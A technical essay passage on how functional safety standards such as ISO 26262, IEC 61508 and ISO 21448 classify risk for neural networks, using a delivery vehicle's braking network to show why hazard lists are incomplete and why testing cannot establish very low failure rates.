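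| Pedestrian ahead in thick fog, a few times a year | E2 | 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 | B |
| Pedestrian ahead at night in heavy rain, about once a month | E3 | 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 | C |
| Pedestrian ahead by day, on almost every trip | E4 | 3 + 4 + 3 = 10 | D |

Engineers then write a *safety goal* for every hazardous event above QM and derive all further safety requirements from these goals (*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, 2020). The four events in the table share the goal "brake for people in the vehicle's path". A shared goal takes the highest class among its events, so the braking function is ASIL D.

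### What exposure measures

Exposure rates how often a listed situation occurs, regardless of how often the network fails in it. If the company retrains the network so that it overlooks pedestrians a hundred times less often, there are still just as many pedestrians on the street, and the class remains ASIL D. The class would also be D for a much worse network. This is intentional, because engineers carry out a HARA before the design exists and use the class to determine how good the design has to be.

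ISO 26262 sets numerical targets for ASIL D hardware, including fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random failures per hour. That target covers failures such as a broken chip, but not a wrong braking command from a chip that is working correctly.

The class also depends on how finely engineers divide the situations. "Pedestrian ahead" is rated E4. "Pedestrian pushing a bicycle across an unlit road away from a crossing", which describes the collision in Tempe, might be E1 or E2, and would receive ASIL A or B if rated separately. ISO 26262 prohibits dividing situations so finely that this inappropriately lowers the class. The rule matters a great deal for unfamiliar inputs, because almost any strange object looks rare when it is listed as a separate situation.

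For many situations, engineers can take exposure ratings from standard tables, such as those of the German Association of the Automotive Industry. These tables reflect how people drive, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a research review, warns that estimates from human traffic data may not fit automated vehicles, which can behave differently. Johansson and Sanfridson, two automotive engineers, and their co-authors point out that an automated vehicle also changes its own exposure when it makes decisions that reduce its risk. If the delivery vehicle slows down near schools, it will seldom be travelling at 36 km/h when a child steps out. But it slows down only if its software recognises the school, so the exposure rating depends on the same software whose class the engineers are trying to determine.

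*On the Application of ISO 26262* describes controllability as the ability of an average driver who is fit to drive and has standard training to avoid the harm. With such a driver on board, engineers might rate the daytime event C2, which would lower the class to ASIL C. That rating assumes the driver is watching the road, but the operator in Tempe was not.

### Severity and the software's control

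In MIL-STD-882E, the risk of a hardware failure depends on its severity and its probability. For software, the standard replaces probability with how much control the software has, on the grounds that the failure probability of a single software function cannot be estimated from historical data. Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021), who do safety research for the US Navy, explain how this works for the Navy's weapons and other systems in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*.

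Engineers first assign a *software control category*. Category 1 is software that controls dangerous hardware autonomously, and category 5 is software with no effect on safety. Engineers then combine the category with the severity of the hazard to find the *software criticality index*, where 1 is the most critical.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
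| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A death counts as catastrophic. If the delivery vehicle were military and its network alone decided when to brake, the network would be in category 1 and have index 1. If an independent second system could also prevent the collision, the network might qualify for category 3 and index 2. The procedure does not require an estimate of how common ponies are. Each index comes with a *level of rigor*, a set of analyses and tests that engineers must complete before treating the software as acceptably safe.

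### Tolerable failure rates

In IEC 61508, the class is the *safety integrity level* (SIL) of a *safety function*, a function that brings a machine into a safe state or keeps it there. If the function is needed at most once a year, the SIL limits the average probability that it fails when needed. If it is needed more often or runs continuously, the SIL limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

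| SIL | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the boiler with the gas valve would overheat dangerously once in five years without protection, or 0.2 times a year, and its owner tolerates one such accident in 10,000 years. The protection may then fail in at most 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of the cases in which the boiler needs it, which corresponds to SIL 3. A single valve that is stuck open one time in a thousand does not meet this target, but two such valves in series do if they stick independently.

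*Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that an ASIL combines how much a protection has to reduce the risk with how dependably it has to work, which IEC 61508 treats separately. In the boiler example, the engineers first calculate the required reduction and then choose the SIL. *Risk Management Core* accepts that the combined approach has worked for existing driver assistance systems, but separates the two steps again for automated driving because the technology is so new.

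The braking network issues 36,000 commands an hour. If it had to meet SIL 3 in continuous use, it would be allowed at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or 360 billion commands. A held-out test with 260,000 images is far too small to show that it meets this limit.

IEC 61508 does not usually require such a demonstration for software. It distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a worn contact, from *systematic failures*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023), the final draft of the technical report TR 5469, repeats the standard's definition: a systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing or the procedures can eliminate it. A network that fails to detect a pony fails systematically, because it will miss the pony in the same image every time until engineers change the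 network. IEC 61508 prescribes development methods for each SIL to counter systematic failures in software, such as careful specification and particular kinds of testing. Developers who use the methods for SIL 3 may claim SIL 3 without counting failures.

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has five levels based on the severity of a failure's effects, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety).

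### The argument from the incomplete list

The procedures differ in what they count, but each starts from hazards that somebody has identified. This gives rise to an argument against risk classes for networks such as the one in the delivery vehicle:

1. A risk class rests on a list of hazardous situations.
2. For a network that operates in an open world, engineers cannot complete this list from the design.
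3. The risk class of such a network therefore rests on an incomplete list.

The first premise describes ISO 26262 well. According to *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018), engineers have to describe all operational situations and operating modes in which a malfunction leads to a hazardous event. The premise describes MIL-STD-882E and DO-178C less well, because one catastrophic outcome can be enough to determine the severity under those standards.

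One of two reasons to accept the second premise is the number of situations engineers would have to rate. If they distinguish eight types of road, six kinds of weather, four light conditions, ten kinds of road user, five manoeuvres and four speeds, they get 38,400 situations. With six malfunctions each, that makes 230,400 hazardous events. At one minute per rating, one person would need 3,840 hours, or about two years of work, and the list would still leave out road users such as ponies.

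Bagschik, Reschka and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, analyse a driverless vehicle that protects road workers on the hard shoulder of motorways. They conclude that the usual methods of identifying hazards do not suit automated vehicles, because even a vehicle with few functions can encounter so many different driving situations. They instead combine a model of the vehicle's skills with a general description of traffic scenes and a structured search for malfunctions. This makes the search for hazards more systematic, but it can find only hazards that can be described with the model and the scene description.

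The other reason is that engineers cannot determine a network's failure modes by inspecting its weights. They can still list unsafe commands before training, as in STPA, so a list of vehicle-level hazards can be nearly complete. But the second premise holds for the situations that lead to those hazards, and exposure ratings apply to situations.

*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) analyzes the hazards of SimLingo, a vision-language-action model for driving. Its operational scenarios are things a vehicle normally does on the road. For each scenario, the analysis works out the effect of a malfunction and rates that effect, then sets safety goals for the most important hazards. This is a reasonable reading of ISO 26262, which concerns malfunctions during intended use and foreseeable misuse. But the inputs most likely to mislead a network are not typical of normal driving,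 so the scenarios leave out many of them.

Hazard lists for conventional systems are also incomplete. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification* cites Van Eikema Hommes's criticism that ISO 26262 gives little specific guidance on identifying hazards in a structured way, a problem that affects ordinary brakes too. Conventional systems and neural networks differ in degree here, because engineers can apply decades of experience with ordinary brakes to each new one, while their experience with a network may no longer apply after it is retrained.

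### Assigning the top class on severity alone

An engineer can object that the list does not need to be complete. The delivery vehicle can kill a pedestrian, and pedestrians are common, so braking is already ASIL D, the highest class. Ponies, fallen wardrobes and toad-crossing signs cannot raise it. Similarly, DO-178C assigns Level A to software that can bring down an airliner, however rare the circumstances.

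The objection is correct for a vehicle of this size and speed, but it is less convincing for machines that would otherwise receive a middle class. If the worst event listed for a small pavement robot travelling at 6 km/h is that it bumps into people's legs, the ratings might be S1, E4 and C2, which gives ASIL A. If nobody thought of the robot stopping across a lowered kerb and forcing a wheelchair user into the traffic, the list would omit an event that might be rated S3, E3 and C2, which gives ASIL B. A company could avoid this error by giving every robot ASIL D, but the class would then no longer distinguish a van from a robot that mostly causes bruises.

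Situations missing from the list also remain a problem when a manufacturer assigns the top class, because engineers use the same list to write requirements and choose tests. If a manufacturer assigns ASIL D without having thought of ponies, its ASIL D braking function will have no requirement or test that concerns them.

### When the required evidence does not exist

Nagy and Sivapragasam studied the difference between assigning a risk class and meeting its requirements. They invented a system of two robots that carry hazardous packages to one recipient. The robots navigate first by satellite, then with a neural network that recognises the recipient from the side. The researchers train this network on artificial images. Delivery to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic accident.

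Nagy and Sivapragasam found no gap in the procedure for assigning the class, which gives the same severity, control category and criticality index whether a function uses a neural network or ordinary code. They did find a gap between the required evidence and what engineers can produce. Index 1 requires analysis of the program code, including *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) or an equivalent. They conclude that engineers would probably be unable to complete the required work for a neural network.

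MC/DC is a way of checking whether tests have exercised each condition in a program. Suppose a conventional program brakes if there is an obstacle and the vehicle is approaching it, or if someone has pressed the emergency button. The tests must show that each of the three conditions can change the decision by itself.

| Obstacle | Approaching | Button | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
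| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in the obstacle, the first and third only in the approach, and the last two only in the button. If a programmer had left out the button, the fourth test would reveal the omission.

The code that runs a neural network has hardly any conditions of this kind. It multiplies and adds in loops, and processing a single image can execute nearly every line. High coverage is therefore easy to reach, but testers learn almost nothing from it about the braking, which depends on the weights. They could also treat every ReLU unit as a condition and test whether it switches, but they would have no requirement to check the result against, because nobody wrote the unit to represent an obstacle or a button.

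Nagy and Sivapragasam note that testing every possible input is feasible in theory for some designs but takes far too long even for small systems. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Nagy and Sivapragasam also propose a scoring system in which one point is enough for a function to need special treatment. A function scores one point if developers built it from approximations of reality, such as simulated data, and another if the data are only a sample of what the function will encounter. They add that if the training data contained every possible input, developers could write ordinary code instead. Their second criterion is close to the second premise of the argument above, because nobody has listed every input that a network needing training on a sample could receive.

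Their main advice is to avoid index 1 by reducing the network's control over the hardware. For a catastrophic hazard, category 3 gives index 2, which does not require code-level analysis. The network is no better understood after this change, so the lower index is justified only if the added protection works when the network fails.

Another response is to accept that a network should not perform a function alone if the top class requires evidence that engineers cannot produce for a network. The classification has then worked, because it has identified a design they cannot justify. According to ISO/IEC, some international standards explicitly forbid AI in safety functions. Such a ban is little help to a manufacturer that wants to use a network because no conventional program can recognise pedestrians nearly as well.

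### A rating for "lack of generalization"

Pavlitska and colleagues apply the standard procedures to the weakness behind many failures on unfamiliar inputs. Their hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) rates the severity of a collision with an undetected object as fatal injury. From this they derive the safety goal that the car must reliably detect and classify objects in diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios.

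They also carry out a threat analysis under ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle cybersecurity standard. The analysis combines the impact of an attack with its feasibility. They rate the impact of an unseen object as high, because it could lead to a crash, and the feasibility as medium, giving "rare input" as the reason, which results in a high risk level. To treat the risk, they suggest using more varied training data and detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

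A high rating seems right, but calling the input rare obscures how often such failures could happen. Suppose there are 2,000 kinds of strange object, and a delivery vehicle meets each kind once in 20,000 hours. It then meets a strange object of some kind once every ten hours. If the network overlooks one in a hundred of these objects, it fails once in 1,000 hours, and a fleet of 100 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day has one such failure daily, possibly with a different kind of object each time.

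The reason also confuses how rarely an object appears by chance, which matters for safety, with how feasible an attack is. In the threat that Pavlitska and colleagues describe, someone deliberately puts a previously unseen object in front of the car. How feasible this is depends on access to the road and on knowing which objects the network misses. Pavlitska and colleagues do give a reason of this type for a manipulated sticker on a vehicle, which is that the attacker has to get physically close.

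Some ratings depend on assumptions that vary from row to row. Pavlitska and colleagues rate implausible outputs C2 because a driver may be able to regain control, but they rate manipulated inputs C3 because highly automated cars have no driver to fall back on. Under the sum rule, going from C2 to C3 raises the ASIL by one level.

The safety goal is the hardest part to use. An engineer can test whether a valve closes within two seconds, but not whether detection is reliable in "previously unseen" scenarios, because any scenario in the test is one the engineers have already thought of. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that their risk levels are subjective, based on their own judgement rather than accident data or the opinions of several experts. A rough rating is enough for their purpose, which was to find the areas that need closer study.

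### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but the braking network may overlook a pony without malfunctioning. The car industry's separate standard on the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), ISO 21448 (2022), covers functions that work as designed but are not good enough for a situation, as well as foreseeable misuse.

*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) applies the standard's causal chain to neural networks. A *triggering condition* in the environment, such as a pony in low sun, combines with a *functional insufficiency*, such as a network trained without images of ponies. This produces an *output insufficiency*, in which the network classifies the road as clear, and then hazardous behaviour, in which the vehicle does not brake. The chain explains how a crash can happen without a defect, as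 in Philadelphia. It is most useful after engineers have found the triggering condition.

ISO 21448 also covers conditions that the developers have not found. It divides scenarios into four areas, depending on whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. A pedestrian in low sun may be a known, hazardous scenario. If the developers add a radar that detects such pedestrians, it becomes known and harmless. A truck carrying traffic lights was an unknown, hazardous scenario, and it became known when somebody encountered one. The developers must make both hazardous areas small enough, by improving the function and by searching for unknown scenarios through analysis, simulation and driving.

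This describes the delivery vehicle's problem more accurately than a closed list does, but it does not produce a new kind of risk class. *Risk Management Core* finds that ISO 21448 mostly refers back to ISO 26262 for evaluating risk. Engineers still have to estimate the size of the unknown area. They can record how often test drives turn up new hazardous scenarios, and stop testing when this happens rarely enough.

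A low ASIL also does not rule out hazards of this kind. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) argues that a component rated QM can still cause a SOTIF hazard. Suppose the delivery vehicle sharpens its camera images before they reach the braking network. If the sharpening software crashes, the vehicle detects the failure and uses the original images, so the engineers rate the software QM. In fog, however, the software may work as designed and still smooth away the faint outline of a child, a hazard the HARA missed because it covered only malfunctions.

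### Standards for safety functions that contain AI

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, appeared in 2024 and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Pavlitska and colleagues consider it the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in cars. It covers properties of AI systems including robustness, generalisation and predictability, and recommends measures such as redundancy and more varied training data. A manufacturer can use it to decide what evidence to collect about a network, but not to find gaps in the list of scenes.

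TR 5469 adds a second classification alongside the SIL, with *usage levels* for what the AI does in a system and *technology classes* for how well engineers can justify it. The usage levels are easy to apply to the delivery vehicle.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example for the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-relevant system, can make decisions automatically | The braking network |
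| A2 | Part of the safety-relevant system, makes no such decisions | A network that diagnoses worn brake sensors |
| B1 | Used only in development, the resulting function can decide automatically | A program that generates braking software |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automatic decisions | A program that suggests test scenes to engineers |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A route planner that avoids busy streets, so the vehicle has to brake hard less often |
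| D | Separated from the safety function, without effect on it | A network that sorts parcels in the cargo box |

The technology class depends on what engineers already know. In Class I, they can develop and review the AI with existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the AI the necessary properties. In Class III, nobody can yet identify a sufficient set of methods.

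The stopping-distance network with two ReLU units could be in Class I, because engineers know the physical law and can compare it with the network's output at every speed. ISO/IEC confirm that a model based on a known scientific relationship can be transparent and complete enough to show that it meets functional safety requirements. No such law exists for street scenes, so the braking network is in Class II if one believes that varied data, extensive tests and a supervising system are sufficient, and in Class III otherwise. The scheme does not settle this disagreement, but it prevents a manufacturer from presenting a high SIL as proof that suitable methods exist.

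The draft also warns against continuously improving a model after testing, because its behaviour moves away from what engineers verified. Adding ponies to the delivery vehicle's training data, for example, may weaken the evidence that it handles pedestrians safely, even if its usage level and technology class remain the same.

TR 5469 is an informative report without binding requirements. Its intended successor, the technical specification TS 22440, is still in preparation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, Part 3, contains examples of application. The comment period on its committee draft ended on 11 April 2026, and the text can still change considerably before publication.

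Aviation is in a similar position. DO-178C requires developers to trace code back to written requirements, and nobody can trace an individual neural network weight to a requirement. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a standard for machine learning in aircraft, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft at the end of 2025. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on its first detailed rules for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

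The British Safety-Critical Systems Club's (SCSC) assurance objectives for autonomous systems address unfamiliar inputs directly. One reads: "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." An earlier version also mentioned test and verification data. The objective addresses the right problem, but a manufacturer still has to decide which inputs are inconsistent with the training data and what counts as tolerating them.

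### Limits on outcomes instead of a list

Johansson, Sanfridson and their co-authors consider the HARA of ISO 26262 not directly suitable for automated driving, partly because the number of relevant situations may be vast. They propose defining classes of consequences and setting a maximum frequency for each, instead of deriving the safety goals from a list of situations. A regulator might, for instance, permit at most one death per 100 million hours of driving and one serious injury per 10 million.

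Under such a *quantitative risk norm*, all deaths count towards the same limit, whether they happen at an ordinary sunny junction or in a situation that nobody had imagined. Dividing situations more finely therefore cannot lower the requirement. The manufacturer can state the goal without listing every situation, but to show that the vehicle stays below the limit, it still needs to know how often the network will fail on the street.

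## Estimating how often the network will fail

The delivery vehicle's manufacturer can split the hourly rate of hazardous braking failures, r, into two terms:

r = r_in + λq

Here r_in is the rate of failures in familiar conditions, λ is how many unfamiliar situations the vehicle meets per hour, and q is the probability that such an encounter ends in a hazardous command. Test drives in the home city provide some evidence about r_in but much less about λ and q, because the recordings barely cover unfamiliar situations.

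### An unknown between 0 and 1

Suppose the vehicle meets an unfamiliar situation once in 10,000 hours, so λ = 0.0001 per hour. The second term then depends only on q, and it can fall within the range of any safety integrity level (SIL) or outside all of them.

| q | λq (hazardous failures per hour) | SIL with this range |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 |
| 0.0005 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 |
| 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
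| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | None |

The term ranges from 0 when q is 0 to 10⁻⁴ when q is 1. The upper value is ten times the highest rate that SIL 1 allows. To meet SIL 3, the vehicle needs a q of at most 0.001, even if it never fails in familiar conditions.

Engineers decide which inputs count as unfamiliar, and their decision changes both λ and q. In the earlier example, the vehicle met a strange object every ten hours and overlooked one in a hundred of them, so λ was 0.1 per hour and q was 0.01. If the engineers count only the strangest of these objects, λ falls, but q probably rises.

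A team learns little about q from test driving when λ is small. At λ = 0.0001 per hour, the vehicle meets an average of one unfamiliar situation in 10,000 hours. If encounters happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of meeting none in that time, and so learning nothing about q, is e^(−0.0001 × 10,000) = e^(−1), or 37%. A single encounter that ends well is only weak evidence that q is low, since a network with q = 0.95 would still handle one encounter in twenty correctly.

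### The rule of three

If hazardous failures occur at a constant rate r, the probability that t hours of testing contain none is e^(−rt), which is about 5% when rt = 3. After t hours without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that r is below 3/t. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

To support a rate of one failure in ten million hours, the limit for SIL 3, the manufacturer needs about 30 million failure-free hours of testing. Collecting the 3,000 harmless encounters that would support q ≤ 0.001 takes about the same time if the network meets one unfamiliar situation per 10,000 hours. If one hazardous failure occurs during the test, the manufacturer needs about 47 million hours in total.

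A fleet of 100 vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would need 82 years to reach 30 million hours. A fleet of 10,000 would need 300 days, so a very large operator could collect the hours, but its vehicles might kill people during the test. If the true rate were 10⁻⁴ per hour, the larger fleet would have ten hazardous failures a day. The hours also count as evidence only if the test streets resemble the streets where the vehicles later drive and nobody retrains the network in the meantime.

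### Why testing cannot establish very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA made the classic argument against relying on such tests. They considered a program that must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this limit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. If engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure. At ten inputs a second, the limit is about three failures per million billion inputs.

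One possible shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first bug was removed and on 0.08% after its sixth was removed. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

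Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine the outputs by vote. If the versions fail independently, they will extremely rarely fail at the same time. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A short test can easily miss shared failures. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing will probably contain no joint failure, and engineers who assume independence would then calculate a joint failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is over 300 times too low. Copies of a neural network have the same problem, as D'Amour's image classifiers showed when they made shared errors.

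Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems. A program that receives one input a month in use but can process a test input in a tenth of a second would need only 16 days of testing to reach their target. The braking network lacks this advantage because it receives ten images a second. A modern computer could process stored images much faster than that, but testers would need billions of new images labelled with the right commands, including unfamiliar images, which nobody has.

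They conclude that engineers must either accept less demanding reliability targets or give up measuring reliability by experiment. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise finds that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the general industrial standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, while another part recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

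For conventional software, developers can support a test result with code review or a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The braking network has no written specification that covers ponies, and reviewing its code reveals almost nothing about how it will brake. Butler and Finelli's argument therefore applies more strongly to neural networks than to the programs they had in mind.

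### The long tail

The time needed to find unfamiliar situations also depends on how many kinds there are. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman (2026) compares collecting driving data to studying a lottery by buying tickets. A million tickets are enough to learn the odds of the small prizes, but they probably won't include a jackpot winner. Koopman estimates that the odds of dying in a car crash during one mile of driving are roughly the same as the odds of winning the American Powerball jackpot with three tickets.

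Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, expects rare events on the road to have a *heavy tail*. Each kind of event is very unlikely, but there are so many kinds that their combined risk is considerable. The table compares two cities with the same λ. In both, engineers drive for a million hours and successfully retrain the network after every new kind of event.

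| | City with 100 kinds of rare event | City with 10,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in a million hours | Once in 100 million hours |
| λ before the test | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Kinds encountered during the test | 63 | About 100 |
| λ after the test | 0.000037 | 0.000099 |

The work removes almost two thirds of the risk in the first city but 1% in the second, although the engineers fixed more problems there. They could not tell the two cities apart with a 10,000-hour test, because it would include about one encounter in either city.

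Streets may be worse than the second city. Many rare events are new combinations of ordinary things, like the truck carrying traffic lights. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then drive on, but if a road worker is holding it, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Streets also change, so new kinds of event keep appearing. Retraining does not always work, either. Koopman cites a March 2026 report in *Wired* about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo's robotaxis learn to stop for school buses.

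He doubts that developers will solve the heavy-tail problem in the foreseeable future. This is an expert's judgement, and the essay does not measure how heavy the tail is. It also defines any mistake by a car without an equipment defect as an edge case, meaning something the training data covered too thinly. That definition moves all of r_in into λq. Even braking late for a child on an ordinary sunny street would count as encountering an unfamiliar input, so λ cannot be estimated separately from the failures.

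### Lohn's calculation and experiments

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, was more hopeful about unfamiliar inputs, though not about networks' reliability in general. He began with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The best classifiers of the time chose the right label for just under 90% of images. They had it among their top five guesses for just under 100%, but even by this easier measure they failed on more than one image in a hundred.

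Lohn compared this with the most lenient level in his list of standards, an aviation level of about one failure in 1,000 hours. A system that processes ten images a second handles 36 million images in that time, so it needs an accuracy of 0.99999997. The lowest automotive level is a thousand times stricter. Lohn acknowledged that some standards, including MIL-STD-882E and DO-178C, avoid numerical failure rates for software, and he used the figures only to show the size of the gap.

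The calculation counts every wrong label as a dangerous failure, which is too strict for many machines. The delivery vehicle can miss a pedestrian in five consecutive images and still stop in time. Lohn also notes that a system can be more reliable than its components. But even a classifier with 99% accuracy errs 360,000 times too often to meet the aviation level, and engineers cannot close that gap by assuming that consecutive misses are independent.

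Lohn then tested the common view that neural networks are brittle, meaning that they work well within certain bounds and break down quickly outside them. He altered 1,000 random ImageNet photographs in ten ways, at ten strengths each:

- Gaussian, average and motion blur;
- Gaussian, speckle and salt-and-pepper noise;
- darkening and brightening;
- one large covered patch, or many small ones with about the same total area.

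He tested five existing networks (VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50) on the altered pictures without retraining them. Accuracy mostly declined gradually, though in some cases it dropped more suddenly. As Gaussian blur increased, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line, then levelled off well above random guessing. Many small patches, which resemble falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch. The best network depended on the alteration. The VGG networks handled changes in brightness comparatively well, while Inception and Xception did comparatively well with noise. Inception did badly on darkened and brightened pictures.

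For speech, Lohn used published results for Deep Speech 2, a program that turns recordings into text. The table gives the share of words that the program and human listeners each got wrong on four of the ten test sets.

| Recordings | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud | 3.1% | 5.0% |
| Speakers with Indian accents | 22.9% | 22.2% |
| Real background noise | 21.6% | 11.8% |
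| Simulated background noise | 42.6% | 31.3% |

People handled noise better than the program did, but their error rates also rose steeply. Lohn concludes that the program's performance declines gradually, and by a similar amount to people's. He adds that its training data may have contained similar accents and noise, so some of these recordings may not have been out of distribution.

### Grading inputs by distance

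Based on these results, Lohn proposes that certifiers sort situations into grades such as in-distribution, near-distribution, somewhat OOD, far OOD and very far OOD. They would then estimate how often the system encounters each grade and set a required performance for it. They could measure distance from the training data mathematically or use qualitative levels, like those the car industry uses for severity and exposure. Lohn argues that an alarm for unfamiliar inputs is not enough, because a car without a steering wheel still has to do something when the alarm goes off.

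The proposal replaces λq in the rate formula with a sum over the grades, each with its own λ and q. The table below uses invented frequencies for the delivery vehicle. It divides the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour equally among r_in and the four unfamiliar grades, so each may contribute 2 × 10⁻⁸. The last column applies the rule of three.

| Grade | Encounters per hour | Highest permitted q | Failure-free trials needed |
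|---|---|---|---|
| Near-distribution | 0.01 | 0.000002 | 1,500,000 |
| Somewhat OOD | 0.001 | 0.00002 | 150,000 |
| Far OOD | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 15,000 |
| Very far OOD | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 1,500 |

The rarest grades need the fewest trials because the network is allowed to fail in them more often. Engineers could stage 1,500 very strange scenes on a test track or in a simulator instead of waiting 150 million hours to meet them on the street. But the trials support the claimed q only if the staged scenes are a fair sample of those the vehicle will meet, and nobody has a list of such scenes to sample from.

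The grades also have to correspond to how often the network fails. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) offers some evidence that they can. It studied shifts in which the link between an example's source and its label changes, and found that the size of the shift strongly predicted accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples. However, the researchers set the size of the shift themselves, and no one controls it when a network is used on a street. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) measured, for 50 networks trained on radar images, how much of each test set lay close to the training data in a network's internal representation, but on most of the test sets this share had no significant relation to accuracy. This compares networks rather than inputs, so it does not refute Lohn's proposal, but it is a reason to check any distance measure before basing grades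 on it.

### Predicting accuracy under shift from test accuracy

If accuracy in familiar conditions predicted accuracy in unfamiliar ones, the manufacturer could estimate q from ordinary tests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each one's accuracy on held-out data with its accuracy on shifted data. When they plotted the two accuracies on a scale stretched near 0% and 100%, the points often lay close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected set of similar photographs, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on satellite images from later years.

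The relationship has held up well enough that *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) calls it trivial for language models and removes its effect before making other comparisons. An engineer could use it to choose between networks. A manufacturer that has tested twenty networks in both its home city and a second city can fit a line to the scores, then predict a new network's score in the second city from its score at home. The line applies only to that shift, and fitting it requires labelled images from the second city, so the manufacturer can't fit one for an object that nobody has recorded.

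Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one test, models learned to recognise tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and then classified images from another. Among models with 95% accuracy on held-out images, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the positive relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can reverse. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the right label, and added wrong labels to the training data. Among networks that had memorised all the wrong labels, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. When the researchers left out the wrong labels, or prevented complete memorisation, the relationship was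 positive again. In a simpler simulation with wrong labels, more training data raised accuracy on familiar data and lowered it on shifted data.

A positive relationship across a whole dataset can also hide a negative one in much of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used up to 1,800 models that separate normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. The correlation between accuracy on familiar X-rays and accuracy on all 71,433 X-rays from a new hospital system was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of the new X-rays, it was −0.60, so models that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on these. The researchers had searched for such subsets, which could have turned up a coincidence, but they checked the result on models they had not used in the search, and randomly chosen subsets kept the positive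 correlation. The effect varied a lot between datasets. In one collection of drawings and photographs, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only 6% of the images.

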